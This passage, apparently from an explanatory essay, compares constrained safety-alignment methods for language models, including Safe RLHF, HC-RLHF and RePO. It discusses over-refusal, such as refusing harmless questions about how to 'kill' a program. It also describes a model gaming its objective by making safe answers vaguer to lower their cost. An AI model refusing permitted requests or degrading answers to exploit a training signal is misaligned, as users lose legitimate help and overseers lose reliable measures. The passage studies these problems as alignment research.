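The usual reply is that developers can keep correcting the cost model, as Dai and colleagues did in each round. They also had people judge the final answers, and these judgments are their best evidence because the language model had no chance to train against them. The reply is weaker for harms that neither the attackers nor the annotators thought of. It also doesn't apply to the HC-RLHF guarantee, which covers the cost model's score but does not cover whether that score is right. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via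 Optimal Dualization* leaves alignment with imperfect reward and safety models to future work.

### Do stricter limits cause needless refusals?

A language model can nearly always refuse, and a refusal nearly always has a low cost, so the model usually has a safe action available, like the warehouse robot with its slow route. But a model that refuses too often is useless, and Dai and colleagues warn against optimizing too hard for harmlessness.

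A limit on every answer makes this danger worse when the cost model makes mistakes. Suppose the cost model wrongly gives a positive cost to every useful answer about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. The language model would have to refuse under a limit on every answer, but an average limit would let it answer if lower costs on its other answers offset this one. Offsetting protects some helpful answers from the cost model's errors, but it protects harmful answers just as well.

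Peng and colleagues reply that average limits cause excessive caution too. With λ = 1, lowering the cost of an already safe answer from −1 to −10 is worth 9 units of reward, so the model can gain by making harmless answers vaguer. RePO gives no such incentive, because on safe answers it trains only for helpfulness. In the tests above, it raised the average reward slightly on both models, while Safe RLHF lowered it. HC-RLHF was also stricter than Safe RLHF without being less helpful. GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers for helpfulness on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30.

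These results suggest that a stricter limit need not make a model less helpful. But the average reward on a safety dataset may not show whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, and neither comparison reports how often the models did so. Strict limits can reduce performance in other settings. When Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B on math problems mixed with harmful examples, it solved 63% of the test problems without a constraint and 27% with one.
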